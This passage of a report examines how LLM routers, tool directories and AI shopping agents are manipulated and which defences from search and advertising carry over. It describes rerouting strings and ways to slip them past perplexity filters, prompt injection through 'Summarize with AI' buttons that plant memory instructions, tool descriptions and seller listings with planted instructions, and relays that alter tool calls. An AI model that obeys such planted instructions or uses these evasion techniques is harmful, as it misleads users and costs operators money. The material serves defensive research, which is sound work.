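The margins of error overlapped, as Arena pointed out in its reply, so the gap is evidence only of luck. That supports the researchers' argument, because a developer who could publish either score would choose 1,069. The margins in the test suggest a typical random error of about 11 points. If so, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points.

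Arena estimated a smaller effect of about 11 points for the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes, and argued that even this would disappear as new votes came in. It also dismissed the researchers' simulation, in which the gains depended on how much variation they assumed between versions. Their paper reports those gains inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

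Fresh votes correct for luck but not for what a developer learns by testing. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In an experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result might not apply to its own leaderboard.

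Arena denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test several versions if it had capacity. It promised to make this policy explicit and to mark a new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Willison thought Arena's first public replies missed the main point, that unpublished scores encourage developers to game the system.

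In one well-documented case, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters, and which differed from the version it released to the public. The leaderboard's operator said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

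### Would a false ranking change a router's choices?

These studies measured changes in rankings, not in the decisions of a router trained on the votes, so the effect of rigged votes on a router is still an inference. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that an attacker who can send many queries and influence how a router handles them may be able to bias its later training.

Small-scale rigging might have little effect on Max, because 500 false votes would be 0.01% of 5 million. The share would be larger on subjects with few votes.

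Developers can influence such a router more easily by making models that voters like. If people prefer confident, friendly answers to correct ones, a router trained on their votes will send more traffic to models with that style, even if nobody casts a false vote. Arena also entered Max on its own leaderboard under a code name, and Max took first place. This shows that voters liked Max's answers, but it would not reveal a bias that the voters shared with the training data.

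Users are beginning to rank routers by vote as well. *RouteJudge* (2026) lets users compare answers obtained through different routers. Its first published ranking, which its developers present as an early snapshot, used only 109 votes, so a few dozen false votes could presumably have changed it.

### Promotions aimed at AI assistants

The best evidence of commercial manipulation in real use comes from Microsoft (2026), which investigated "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Some of these buttons opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, so that the assistant might favour the company in later conversations.

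The researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add, and its promoters advertised it as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

The researchers did not measure how often the requests changed a recommendation. The results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The sample came from links that Microsoft could see in email, so it cannot show how common the practice is on the web.

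The incentive is nevertheless clear, since installing the button once costs almost nothing and might influence every visitor who clicks it. Microsoft did not name the companies, so they avoided even public embarrassment.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, tested whether dishonest sellers could win sales from AI agents. In its simulated market, some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses added false claims to their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Others added instructions for the shopping agent to choose them.

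Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the most aggressive instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the differences between the models are more informative than the exact results. If weaker models are still easier to deceive, a router that sends shopping tasks to them to save money may also expose customers to more manipulation.

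Sellers could also exploit every model without lying, by responding first. The shopping agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a real market with this bias, a restaurant could gain more from responding faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

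### Where does optimisation become deception?

Search engines have long had to separate optimisation from spam. Google encourages clear titles and accurate descriptions, but its spam policies prohibit hidden text and "cloaking", showing the search engine one page and visitors another. Ordinary persuasion falls between the two. A hotel may call itself charming on its website, and readers know to discount the claim.

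Faghih and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether the same distinctions work for tools. The middle column gives the ratio of GPT-4.1's correct uses of the edited tool to its correct uses of the original.

| Change to the description | Ratio with GPT-4.1 | How a search engine's approach would classify it |
|---|---|---|
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | Honest description, if the example works |
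| A longer explanation | 1.3 | Honest description, if it is accurate and relevant |
| A factual claim about the tool's upkeep, users or supporters | 1.1 to 4.8 | Honest if true, deceptive if false |
| Unsupported praise, an instruction to prefer the tool, or both | 3.0 to 7.5 | Persuasion, or an attempt to manipulate the ranking |

The distinction between true and false claims applies well here. A directory could ask toolmakers to prove endorsements or user numbers, and remove any claims they could not prove. In an experiment, Faghih and colleagues added such claims without evidence, and the claims still often worked on GPT-4.1. They had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, so a false claim that is profitable with one model could be useless with another.

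Persuasion is harder to classify. Unsupported praise is usually harmless on a web page because people expect it and discount it, but it had some of the largest effects on the models, which often fail to do so. Tool directories may therefore need a stricter rule than search engines, such as requiring neutral descriptions from everyone.

The ban on hidden text does not transfer directly either. On a web page, text that only the search engine can see is suspicious. But toolmakers write descriptions for a model, and the user may never read them, so a description is not dishonest just because the user can't see it. A better test might be whether the maker would be willing to show the user the text. Microsoft's buttons fail that test because they offered a summary and concealed the instruction to favour the company.

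Instructions need a different test because many are legitimate. A useful test is whether the instruction helps the model match the tool to a task. For example, a weather tool's description may tell the model to use it only for places in Europe, which helps the model choose correctly. An instruction to use the tool whenever possible favours the tool regardless of the task.

These tests could settle the obvious cases, but a directory that relied on reading descriptions would miss subtler ones. Sneh and colleagues found that manipulated descriptions were, on average, slightly more like ordinary text than the originals, as measured by a language model. They were also usually much longer, which might help a filter identify them, though honest makers write long descriptions too.

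Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording solves only part of the problem, because the description still provides no evidence of what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has performed for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a shared system. This would make unsupported claims less useful to toolmakers, but it would also give them a reason to fake the record, as Amazon sellers did with reviews. Whoever collected the record would therefore have to check that the reports came from real use.

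## Which defences from search engines carry over?

Search engines' defences against spam are designed for an attacker who publishes something, such as a web page, and needs it to stay in the rankings for weeks. Model hosts and toolmakers who try to manipulate a router are in much the same position, so these defences work fairly well against them. But a user who alters a query to reach the strong model publishes nothing and may never send that query again. Most search defences work badly against that kind of attack, so routers need other defences for it.

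### Filters that read the text

Some spam is easy to recognise. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen describe pages stuffed with thousands of keywords in colours that people could not see. Search companies employed specialists to find and remove such pages, which was slow and expensive. Programs could do some of this, but *Topical TrustRank* (2006) noted that no single method detected every kind of spam.

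Spammers also learned to hide from the filters. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) found sites that sent search engines and visitors the same page, but covered it with a shop selling counterfeit goods when it opened in a full browser. To see the shop, a search engine would have had to load every page in a full browser, which takes far more computing than reading the text. A router is less exposed to this trick because it usually reads the same text that the model will answer.

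Shafran and colleagues tested a simple text filter against their own rerouting attack. The filter used a small language model to measure perplexity, or how improbable a text is, which is higher for jumbled strings than for ordinary sentences. On school maths questions, it caught 97% of altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. The team then adapted the attack to produce strings with lower perplexity, and the same filter caught none of them.

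The zero comes from testing one string on one router. Across ten strings for each of four routers, perplexity still distinguished an altered maths question from a normal one 66–71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the other two sets of questions, it was barely better than guessing. Adapting also weakened the attack. On the router in the original test, the share of the weak model's maths queries that went to the strong model instead fell from 98% to 70%.

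Even the original result would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. If 100 of every 100,000 queries were altered, the filter would flag 97 of them along with about 3,000 unaltered ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting flagged queries or sending them to the weak model. The second option does less harm, because most unaltered queries go to the weak model anyway. If the router normally sends 20% of queries to the strong model and the false alarms are evenly spread, only about 600 of the 3,000 would get a weaker answer.

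Zhang and colleagues compared five defences on simple questions, using three existing attacks. Two of the attacks add jumbled strings and the third adds readable text. The table gives the range of results across four routers.

| Defence | Success of attacks with jumbled strings | Success of attacks with readable text | Normal queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86–100% | 93–100% | None |
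| Perplexity filter | 6–34% | 93–100% | None, because the team set the threshold that high |
| Prompt Guard, a general attack detector | 2–11% | 0% | Nearly all |
| Llama Guard, a content safety filter | 41–55% | 44–48% | About half |
| Majority vote of the four routers | 99–100% | 100% | Not applicable |
| RerouteGuard | 0% | 0% | Less than 4% on average |

The readable text got past the perplexity filter without being adapted to evade it, because it looked like ordinary writing. Prompt Guard stopped most attacks, but only because it flagged almost everything.

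### How RerouteGuard works

RerouteGuard, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, compares each new query with questions it already knows to be normal.

1. The team collected about 11,600 simple questions and made altered versions of them using the three attacks.
2. They trained a small language model on pairs of questions to recognise whether both were of the same kind (normal or altered) or of different kinds. Some pairs contained a question and its own altered version, so that the model had to learn the effect of the added text and not just differences in topic.
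3. When a query arrives, the detector pairs it with four normal questions from the training data.
4. If at least three of the four comparisons indicate a difference, the detector blocks the query before it reaches the router.

The comparisons were essential, because a similar model trained to judge queries one at a time flagged more than 85% of normal maths and multiple-choice questions, which differed from the open-ended questions in its training data. RerouteGuard takes 0.009 seconds per query, while the fastest of the four routers takes 0.04.

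RerouteGuard's reported accuracy of over 99% is for new strings and texts produced by the same three attacks it was trained on. Half of the test queries were altered, which is presumably far more than in real traffic. On legitimate but difficult questions, accuracy fell to 96%, so RerouteGuard would block about 4% of the queries that most need the strong model.

Zhang and colleagues did test adaptive attackers. An attacker who could see the detector's scores and used them to choose the added text never succeeded. An attacker who fully knew how the detector worked internally succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% when there was no detector. At those rates, the daily cost that a 1,000-query user could shift in the writing-assistant example would fall from $14.40 to about $4.

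This result is much better than the perplexity filter's, but it comes from the detector's designers. They did not test an adaptive version of the readable-text attack because the original does not use feedback. Even with a detector, people must still decide what counts as an attack, since an honest request for step-by-step reasoning can also move a query to the strong model.

### How long does a filter last?

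Search engines have to keep updating their filters. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for about a year. Affiliate links, which earn the site a commission, appeared on 29% of the pages in Google's results, but on only about 2% of pages in a large sample of the web.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results immediately or within two weeks of a change, and pages with many affiliate links then gradually recovered until the next change. By the end of the study, Google's results had improved somewhat, and Bing's had improved more from a worse starting point. Bevendorff and colleagues still concluded that the search engines seemed to be losing to spam.

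Spammers do not always need to adapt quickly. In *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker studied a network of hacked websites that manipulated search rankings. They found that its membership changed little, which they took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it. A filter may therefore seem durable because nobody has a reason to evade it.

The same could happen with routers. An attacker can adapt much faster than a spammer, because a router responds in seconds, while promoting a new site takes about a day, according to Wang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues needed only 120 queries and $0.98 to prepare their attack. But a user who shifts only 29 cents of cost a day has little reason to keep trying to get past a filter, so a modest filter might last for years against casual users. Someone reselling thousands of answers would have more reason to adapt.

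### Does it help to keep the rules secret?

Search companies reveal little about how they fight spam, so spammers have to guess. But they can see whether a page rises or falls in the rankings and try again. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of search engine optimisation, much of it harmless, so secrecy has not stopped people from learning what works.

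Secrecy protects a router even less because different routers make similar mistakes. Some of the strings that Shafran and colleagues made for open routers also worked on OpenRouter and Unify. Zhang and colleagues tested four routers, one of which uses BERT, a small language model. Strings prepared for the other three diverted at least 86% of the maths queries that the BERT router had sent to the weak model. Shared weaknesses also explain why the majority vote in the table failed.

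Secrecy has some value. RerouteGuard did better against attackers who could see only its scores than against those who knew its internal workings. Operators therefore have good reason to keep a detector's files private, as long as they don't rely on secrecy alone.

Hiding which model answered would make attacks like the one by Tang and colleagues harder, because they needed to see the router's choices. But honest customers use the same information to check that they got what they paid for, so hiding it would hurt them more than it would hurt most attackers.

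### Trust from links and history

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, looks for good sites rather than bad ones. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. Once people have identified a few good sites by hand, a program can pass trust along their links to millions of others.

A site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to. If one trusted site links to two others, each receives half of its trust. If another trusted site links to three, each receives a third. A site with links from both would get 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. In the full method, trust also weakens with each link. The scores come from repeating the calculation

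new trust = 0.85 × (trust received through links) + 0.15 × (starting trust),

where only the hand-picked sites have any starting trust.

The researchers applied this to 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. They inspected 1,250 promising candidates and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, government or company. In a sample of other sites, the top groups in the TrustRank ordering contained almost no spam. In a standard ranking based on links alone, almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest group were spam.

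TrustRank's manual checks took weeks, and more than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so it could not distinguish good from bad among them. Spammers could also get links from good sites by posting on message boards, or by offering useful pages that contained hidden links to spam.

Search engines' defences suit model hosts much better than queries, which have no incoming links and often no history. OpenRouter uses just over 80 hosts, so its staff could examine every one, whereas Gyöngyi and colleagues hand-picked 178 sites out of 31 million. Hosts also build up records of errors, speed and test scores. Tool directories, with many thousands of entries, are closer to the web in size, but applying these defences to them would require a signal that honest parties rarely give to bad tools.

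A site's history can also be misleading. Bevendorff and colleagues found sites that began as apparently genuine review pages and later switched to mass-produced spam. Some had probably been sold or hijacked. A host could likewise earn a good record and then degrade its model, so a router has to keep measuring the model's quality.

### Demotion and seizure

Wang and colleagues studied what happens after someone identifies spam. They collected Google results for 16 luxury brands over eight months in 2013 and 2014, and found 7,484 shops selling counterfeits. A fake handbag that cost $20 to make could sell for $250. They also placed test orders and used the order numbers to estimate how sales changed.

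Sales tended to rise and fall with a shop's visibility in the search results. One large operation's pages largely disappeared from the top 100 results in December 2013, and its orders soon dwindled to little or nothing. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the spammers had stopped promoting them. Another operation almost vanished from the top ten in March 2014 but kept hundreds of links in the top 100, and its orders held steady, so a small demotion may achieve little.

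Google also marked some results as possibly hacked, but the label appeared on only 2.5% of the links to counterfeit shops. On average it took between 13 and 32 days to appear.

Demotion carries over well to model hosts because a router controls the traffic it sends them and can cut a host's share within seconds of a bad result. OpenRouter already does something similar by moving hosts with unusually poor results to the back of the queue. Detecting poor quality is the difficult part.

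Brand owners used the courts to take over the web addresses of counterfeit shops. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 addresses in about two years, but the seizures affected only 3.9% of shops in the researchers' sample. A typical seized shop had been visible in search results for seven to ten weeks beforehand. The spammers then redirected visitors from 187 of the 290 seized shops to new ones, after an average of 7 days for one firm's seizures and 15 days for the other's. A new web address cost a few dollars, and seizing one cost 50 to 100 times as much.

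A router's operator can close an account or remove a host without going to court, which avoids most of the delay. The harm to the attacker depends on what they must replace. A host that is removed still has to pay for expensive machines and has a damaged reputation, while a user with a free account needs only another email address, much as the counterfeiters needed only another web address.

### Less time and less money

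A web page is public and usually stays in place, so a search engine can study it for days, revisit it and have a specialist review it. If the search engine removes the page after a month, the spammer loses all the visitors the page would have received later.

A router has to evaluate a query before the model starts answering it. The query is private, and the customer may not allow the operator to keep it for later study. Once the strong model has answered, the money has been spent, and discovering the attack helps only if the same account tries again.

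The company can also spend very little on each check. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 queries to the writing assistant are altered. About eight of them would otherwise have gone to the weak model, and moving them to the stronger model costs the company 14 cents in total. Using the weak model to inspect all 1,000 queries, at the price of an ordinary answer, would cost $2 to prevent that 14-cent loss. A small classifier at the price that Elbakoury and colleagues assume would cost less than 7 cents.

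This rules out some otherwise reasonable defences. Shafran and colleagues considered asking a capable model whether each query looked natural, or having it rewrite the query to remove strange text. Both require an extra model call for every query, and rewriting can also make the answers worse. Elbakoury and colleagues' calculations show how much checks can reduce savings, though their checks are for answer quality. In their example, a cascade reduces costs 9.8-fold with very cheap automatic checks, but only 1.9-fold when a mid-priced model judges the answers.

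### Watching accounts instead of queries

An operator can spread the work of detection over many queries by looking at each user's pattern. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often. This requires only a record of the router's choices and works whatever wording the attacker uses.

Suppose the router normally sends 20% of queries to the strong model, and the operator investigates anyone who gets it for at least 12 of their first 20. An honest user with the normal share would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that number. But a programmer whose honest questions need the strong model 60% of the time would have about a 60% chance. False alarms therefore come mainly from differences in what people need, so a high share is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an attack.

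Shafran and colleagues also suggest giving each user a separate threshold, which the router adjusts to keep the share of that person's queries sent to the strong model steady. If someone adds the same text to every query, all their scores rise, but the threshold rises too, so the strong model still gets only the highest-scoring queries. This limits the loss without anyone having to decide whether the user is cheating. If the limit in the writing-assistant example were 40%, a user with 1,000 daily queries could cost the company at most $9.20, not $20. However, the honest programmer would get weaker answers to some hard questions.

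The router needs some history before it can set a sensible threshold, so an attacker with many new accounts could avoid the limit. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters most where accounts are free. An attacker who needed 50 subscriptions at $20 a month to spread out 1,000 daily queries would pay $1,000, while buying the same answers directly from the strong model's host would cost $600.

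Operators should also watch the strong model's share of all traffic. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that sending easy queries to an expensive model rarely shows up in quality measures, because the answers are fine. The share can rise for innocent reasons, such as a new feature that attracts harder questions.

### Routing from trusted data

The defence with the least direct equivalent in search is to choose the model without relying on the user's text. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing on information the application controls, such as the type of task, the customer's account level and a fixed list of cases that must go to the strong model. A shop could send order-tracking questions to the weak model and contract reviews to the strong one. Queries typed in the order-tracking window would then go to the weak model regardless of their wording.

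An application can route a request using what it already knows, such as which button the user pressed and what they pay for. A search engine could not do the same, because it has to rank pages by what their owners publish.

However, task types are a rough guide to difficulty, so the company gives up some savings. In Elbakoury and colleagues' invented example, sending everything to the strongest model costs $30,000 a month. Simple fixed rules reduce the bill to $8,220, and a classifier that reads each query reduces it to $2,772. The fixed rules achieve 80% of the classifier's savings, if the assumed shares of traffic are realistic and the answers remain good enough.

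In practice, reading the query may help less than that. Elbakoury and colleagues report that a trained router answered 96.28% of 2,500 new questions correctly, while choosing between the models blindly at the same cost gave 96.32%. In a separate test with small open models, no trained router met the required quality, so the system used the largest model for everything. These tests are narrow, and a router could do better on traffic with a more obvious mix of easy and hard work. But a company should check that reading the user's text saves money before accepting the risk.

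The two approaches can also be combined. The application can use trusted data to set the most expensive model a request may reach and how often it may reach it, and a classifier can choose within those limits. A successful rerouting attack then costs the company no more than it has already agreed to spend on that customer. The limits hold only if the application sets them itself, because a program that copies the task type from a form the user fills in lets the user choose the limits.

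## Which defences from online advertising carry over?

An advertising network collects money from advertisers and pays the sites that display their ads, so it can make fraud less profitable even when it can't recognise each fake click. A router that bills customers and pays model hosts can reduce the profit from fraud in the same way.

These defences have not ended advertising fraud, which still takes more than 20% of worldwide ad spending, according to George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026). But many of the gains from manipulating a router are small, so a defence that only reduces them may be enough.

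### Caps on spending

An advertiser can limit what it spends on clicks, so fake clicks can waste its whole budget but no more. An application can similarly limit how many of each customer's queries go to the strong model.

Consider again the writing-assistant user who pays $8 for 1,000 queries a day. Rerouting them all raises the company's cost from $5.60 to $20, a shift of $14.40. With a cap of 300 strong-model queries a day, the most this user can cost the company is

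(300 × $0.02) + (700 × $0.002) = $7.40.

The shifted cost falls to $1.80, and the company still makes a small profit without having to detect the attack.

| Daily cap on strong-model queries | Highest cost of this user | Shifted cost | Company's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $14.40 | −$12.00 |
| 600 | $12.80 | $7.20 | −$4.80 |
| 300 | $7.40 | $1.80 | $0.60 |
| 200 | $5.60 | None | $2.40 |

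An honest user who averages 200 would reach a cap of 200 on about half of all days, although that cap looks best in the table. The same user would almost never reach a cap of 300. A programmer whose honest questions need the strong model 60% of the time would reach 300 halfway through the day, and about 300 later questions would get weaker answers. Raising the cap to 600 for everyone would solve this, but half the original loss would remain.

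A fixed cap also fails against someone with several accounts. Four accounts that each send 250 queries all stay under a cap of 300, so the user can shift the full $14.40 again. The company could instead allow 30 strong-model queries in every 100, or tie the allowance to what the account has paid, as GitHub now does with Copilot credits.

The cap should apply to each customer separately. Suppose the company has ten such customers and a single shared cap of 3,000. A rival could use it up early in the morning with 3,000 hard questions, which would cost the company $60 and leave everyone else with the weak model until the next day. Advertisers exhaust their rivals' budgets in the same way in Wilbur and Zhu's model. A company may still want an overall limit to protect itself from ruin, but it should set that limit high and investigate when spending approaches it.

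### Paying hosts late

Affiliates are independent sites that earn a commission by sending customers to a merchant. According to Edelman's 2008 summary, *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*, a merchant that caught an affiliate cheating usually expelled it and withheld the current month's earnings, but wrote off whatever it had already paid. A dishonest affiliate therefore had almost nothing to lose by cheating.

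Edelman proposed paying everyone later, which gives the merchant more time to detect fraud and more unpaid money to withhold. In his example, a merchant with a 50% chance of catching a cheat within one month might have an 80% chance within three.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that an affiliate spends $400 on traffic to produce a month of fraud that earns $1,000 in commission. If the merchant pays after one month, the affiliate has a 0.5 chance of collecting and can expect a profit of 0.5 × $1,000 − $400 = $100. If the merchant pays after three months, the chance falls to 0.2 and the affiliate can expect to lose $200 (0.2 × $1,000 − $400 = −$200). If the merchant catches the affiliate, the affiliate also loses the commission from its other unpaid months.

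*Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) estimated that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of fraud by delaying payments to affiliates, without reducing its profit. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* reports that this required a delay of two to four months, and that the network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007. The 71% estimate comes from an economic model, not from a trial of delayed payments.

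Edelman acknowledged that honest affiliates would need a bonus for waiting and that delayed payment would not deter cheats with very high profit margins. He also suggested paying trusted affiliates sooner. In 2008, actual payment delays ranged from about a week to about 60 days after the end of the month. Several networks paid their biggest earners weekly, which left the networks the least time to check the accounts that could do the most damage.

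A router could withhold a host's income in the same way. In the earlier example, a host that secretly degraded its model gained $9.39 on revenue of $42.86. If the router withholds that revenue whenever it detects the degraded copy, a detection rate of 22% cancels the gain. When the only penalty was the loss of future traffic, the required rate was 30%.

A longer delay would also help with detection, because some audits of bills and models need many replies before they can flag a problem.

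Delaying payment would hurt hosts more than affiliates, because hosts have large honest earnings at stake and must pay for machines and electricity while they wait. A small host might not survive a three-month delay. A leading developer could refuse such terms, since a router needs its models. Delay therefore seems most practical for new or little-known hosts, with faster payment once they have a good record.

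Wrongly withheld payments are a bigger worry, because most of the quality gaps explained so far came from faults and bad settings. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, a theoretical paper by Min Chen, Abhishek Ray and Subodha Kumar, finds that stricter detection always penalises some honest publishers and may drive away the most trustworthy, according to George Mason University's summary. An advertising network can sometimes do best by combining strict detection with higher payments to publishers. A router that withholds money from hosts might likewise need to charge honest hosts a lower fee.

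The same model also shows that a network may loosen its checks and pay more after removing dishonest publishers. This is risky because it encourages the remaining ones to cheat much more.

The router can also refund customers from money it has not yet paid out. It should base refunds on its own tests or an outside audit, since refunds on request would invite false complaints. Chen recommends that advertisers use third-party auditing tools instead of relying on a network's own reports, and the same advice applies to a router's customers.

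### Charging for refused requests

Making each attempt more expensive can also deter an attacker. Expedia raised the cost of posting fake reviews by accepting reviews only from people who had booked a room. Anthropic does something similar by charging for some requests that its classifiers refuse.

Anthropic normally charges nothing for a refusal that arrives before the model has written anything. It does charge if the request was flagged as a biological risk, as help with developing competing AI models, or as an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. Anthropic says it does this "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It chose these categories because its measurements in September 2026 showed few false alarms in them, though it does not publish the rates. Cybersecurity refusals before any output are still free.

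The charge is the normal price of reading the request. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier for the most capable tier, a refused 600-token question costs 0.3 cents, and 1,000 attempts cost $3, which would hardly deter someone trying to build a weapon. If an agent sends 100,000 tokens of files and history with each request, each attempt costs 50 cents, and 1,000 cost $500. The charge therefore mainly deters automated attempts with long inputs. It doesn't deter someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill.

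Honest users can also be charged for refusals, because Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial life-science work and harmless machine-learning work can trigger the charged categories. If a biologist sends 100 requests of 20,000 tokens and the classifier wrongly flags all of them, the refusals cost $10 at the same assumed price. When each request then falls back to another model, the biologist pays for that model too. Anthropic gives a credit so that most customers don't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse, but the credit does not cover the refused attempt. Refused requests also count towards the customer's rate limit.

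A request can trigger the private-reasoning category by accident. Developers often ask a model to write out its reasoning in a fixed format before answering, and the instruction may be in a tool description that the developer has forgotten. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer pays and gets no answer until they change the prompt.

Charging for mistakes also gives a company a small financial reason to tolerate them. Anthropic limits this problem by charging only where it measures few false alarms, but outsiders need the actual false-alarm rates to judge whether this works.

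### Lists of authorised sellers

Advertisers often buy space through automated auctions that take a fraction of a second. This made it easy to sell space on a worthless or imaginary page as if it belonged to a well-known site such as CNN. Buyers could not tell which companies CNN had authorised to sell its space.

In May 2017 a trade body, the IAB Tech Lab, introduced a simple defence called ads.txt. A website publishes a text file listing the companies allowed to sell its ad space, with its account number at each. Buyers and ad exchanges can download the file and reject offers from anyone else.

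For *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019), Bashir, Arshad and colleagues collected ads.txt files from popular websites 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019. They also loaded the sites' pages and recorded which companies took part in selling the ads.

- **Adoption.** Among sites that sold space through these auctions, the share with a file rose from 47% to 62%.
- **Compliance.** The share of sites with no unauthorised sales in the sample rose from 46% to 77% between April 2018 and April 2019.
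- **Errors.** About 10% of the sites had at least one invalid entry. More than half of the 2,381 different seller names did not match any working web address, often because of typing mistakes.

Google probably drove much of the adoption by announcing that, by the end of 2018, buyers on its exchange would purchase only authorised space by default. But 41% of the sites in the study that sold through Google had no file, so an advertiser willing to buy unverified space could still find it. Unauthorised sales also tended to happen further along the chain of companies, where less reputable firms resold the space.

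Bashir and colleagues could not measure how much fraud the standard prevented. They cite a claim by the company Pixalate that the standard reduced advertising fraud by 10%. An authorised seller can still sell fake views, since the list shows only who has the right to sell.

A model developer could publish a similar list of approved resellers. This would help customers who mistake an unofficial service for an official one. But many customers knowingly choose unofficial resellers, either for a lower price or because the developer does not serve their country, and they would have little reason to check the list. Anyone the licence allows can host an open-weight model, so a list for these models would have to certify quality instead of permission. An approved reseller could also swap the model after the customer had checked the list.

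The advertising industry ran into the same limitation and began work on ads.cert, a standard under which websites would cryptographically sign each offer of ad space. Researchers have proposed an equivalent for model replies.

### Signed responses

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that a message is exactly what the signer sent. Email already uses DKIM signatures to check messages that pass through other companies' servers. Crosley describes a similar proposal by Liu and colleagues, in which the developer would sign the model's name, the tool call and a random value supplied by the customer. The random value stops a router from reusing an old reply.

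In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no provider that enforced this kind of protection between the model and the customer.

Signing a whole reply causes a practical problem because honest routers often change its format. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, propose signing only the parts on which an agent will act:

1. The developer's server puts the tool call into a standard form and signs it.
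2. The router can read and reformat the reply as usual.
3. A small program on the customer's computer converts the tool call back to the standard form and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is missing or does not match, the program blocks the action.

Standing in for a developer, the researchers ran the signing program themselves on new-api, a widely used free relay. The check blocked every altered tool call in recordings of 353 programming exercises and 58 software repairs. It wrongly rejected none of 694 normal replies, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.4%. At that upper limit, an agent making 200 tool calls a day would face almost one false alarm a day. The tests did not cover replies that a router reassembles from a stream or converts between developers' formats, both of which could cause more false alarms.

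The check added about 3 milliseconds to a typical reply time of 17.8 seconds, so speed is not an obstacle. Distributing the public key needs more care, because a dishonest router operator who also supplies the customer's software can include a false key in it.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that covers the request and the entire reply. A trusted company that needs to change either one adds its own signed receipt, so the customer can see who changed what. Because the reply includes the token count, a reseller could not raise the count without invalidating the signature. The prototype passed its tests, but they were run only on a local simulator without a real model.

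According to Guan, a signature shows that a particular company vouched for a particular answer to a particular request, but not that the answer is true, that the company used certain model files, or that it added no hidden instructions.

The value of a signature therefore depends on who signs. If OpenAI signs replies from GPT-5, a reseller can't pass off a small open model as GPT-5 to a customer who checks the signature. But the host of an open-weight model signs its own replies, so it could run a degraded copy, overstate the token count and still sign the reply.

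Developers may also hesitate to sign answers because unauthorised resellers could use the signatures to prove that their answers are genuine, which might attract more customers to them.

### A router sealed in hardware

A signature does not stop a router from copying passwords in a request. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a design that prevents this copying without help from the model developer. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware can also attest to the program inside the enclave by signing a statement that identifies it.

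1. The operator publishes the relay's code and a digital fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The customer, or the customer's coding agent, reviews the code, rebuilds it and confirms that the fingerprint matches.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's computer checks the hardware's statement. It sends nothing if the fingerprint is wrong.
4. The enclave decrypts the request, passes it unchanged to one of a fixed set of addresses, and returns the reply unchanged.

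The rest of the router runs outside the enclave. It picks the account with the developer and bills the customer, but receives only details such as token counts and timing.

In the team's tests, the attacks from the April study by Liu and colleagues, which changed commands and stole secrets, all succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. All 300 requests sent through AEGIS to OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini worked. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte one.

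The sealed relay has only 851 lines of code, so reviewing it is realistic. In a pilot, the researchers planted ten flaws in a small version, and Codex found eight while Claude Code found all ten. These were known flaws, and a malicious operator would try harder to hide one.

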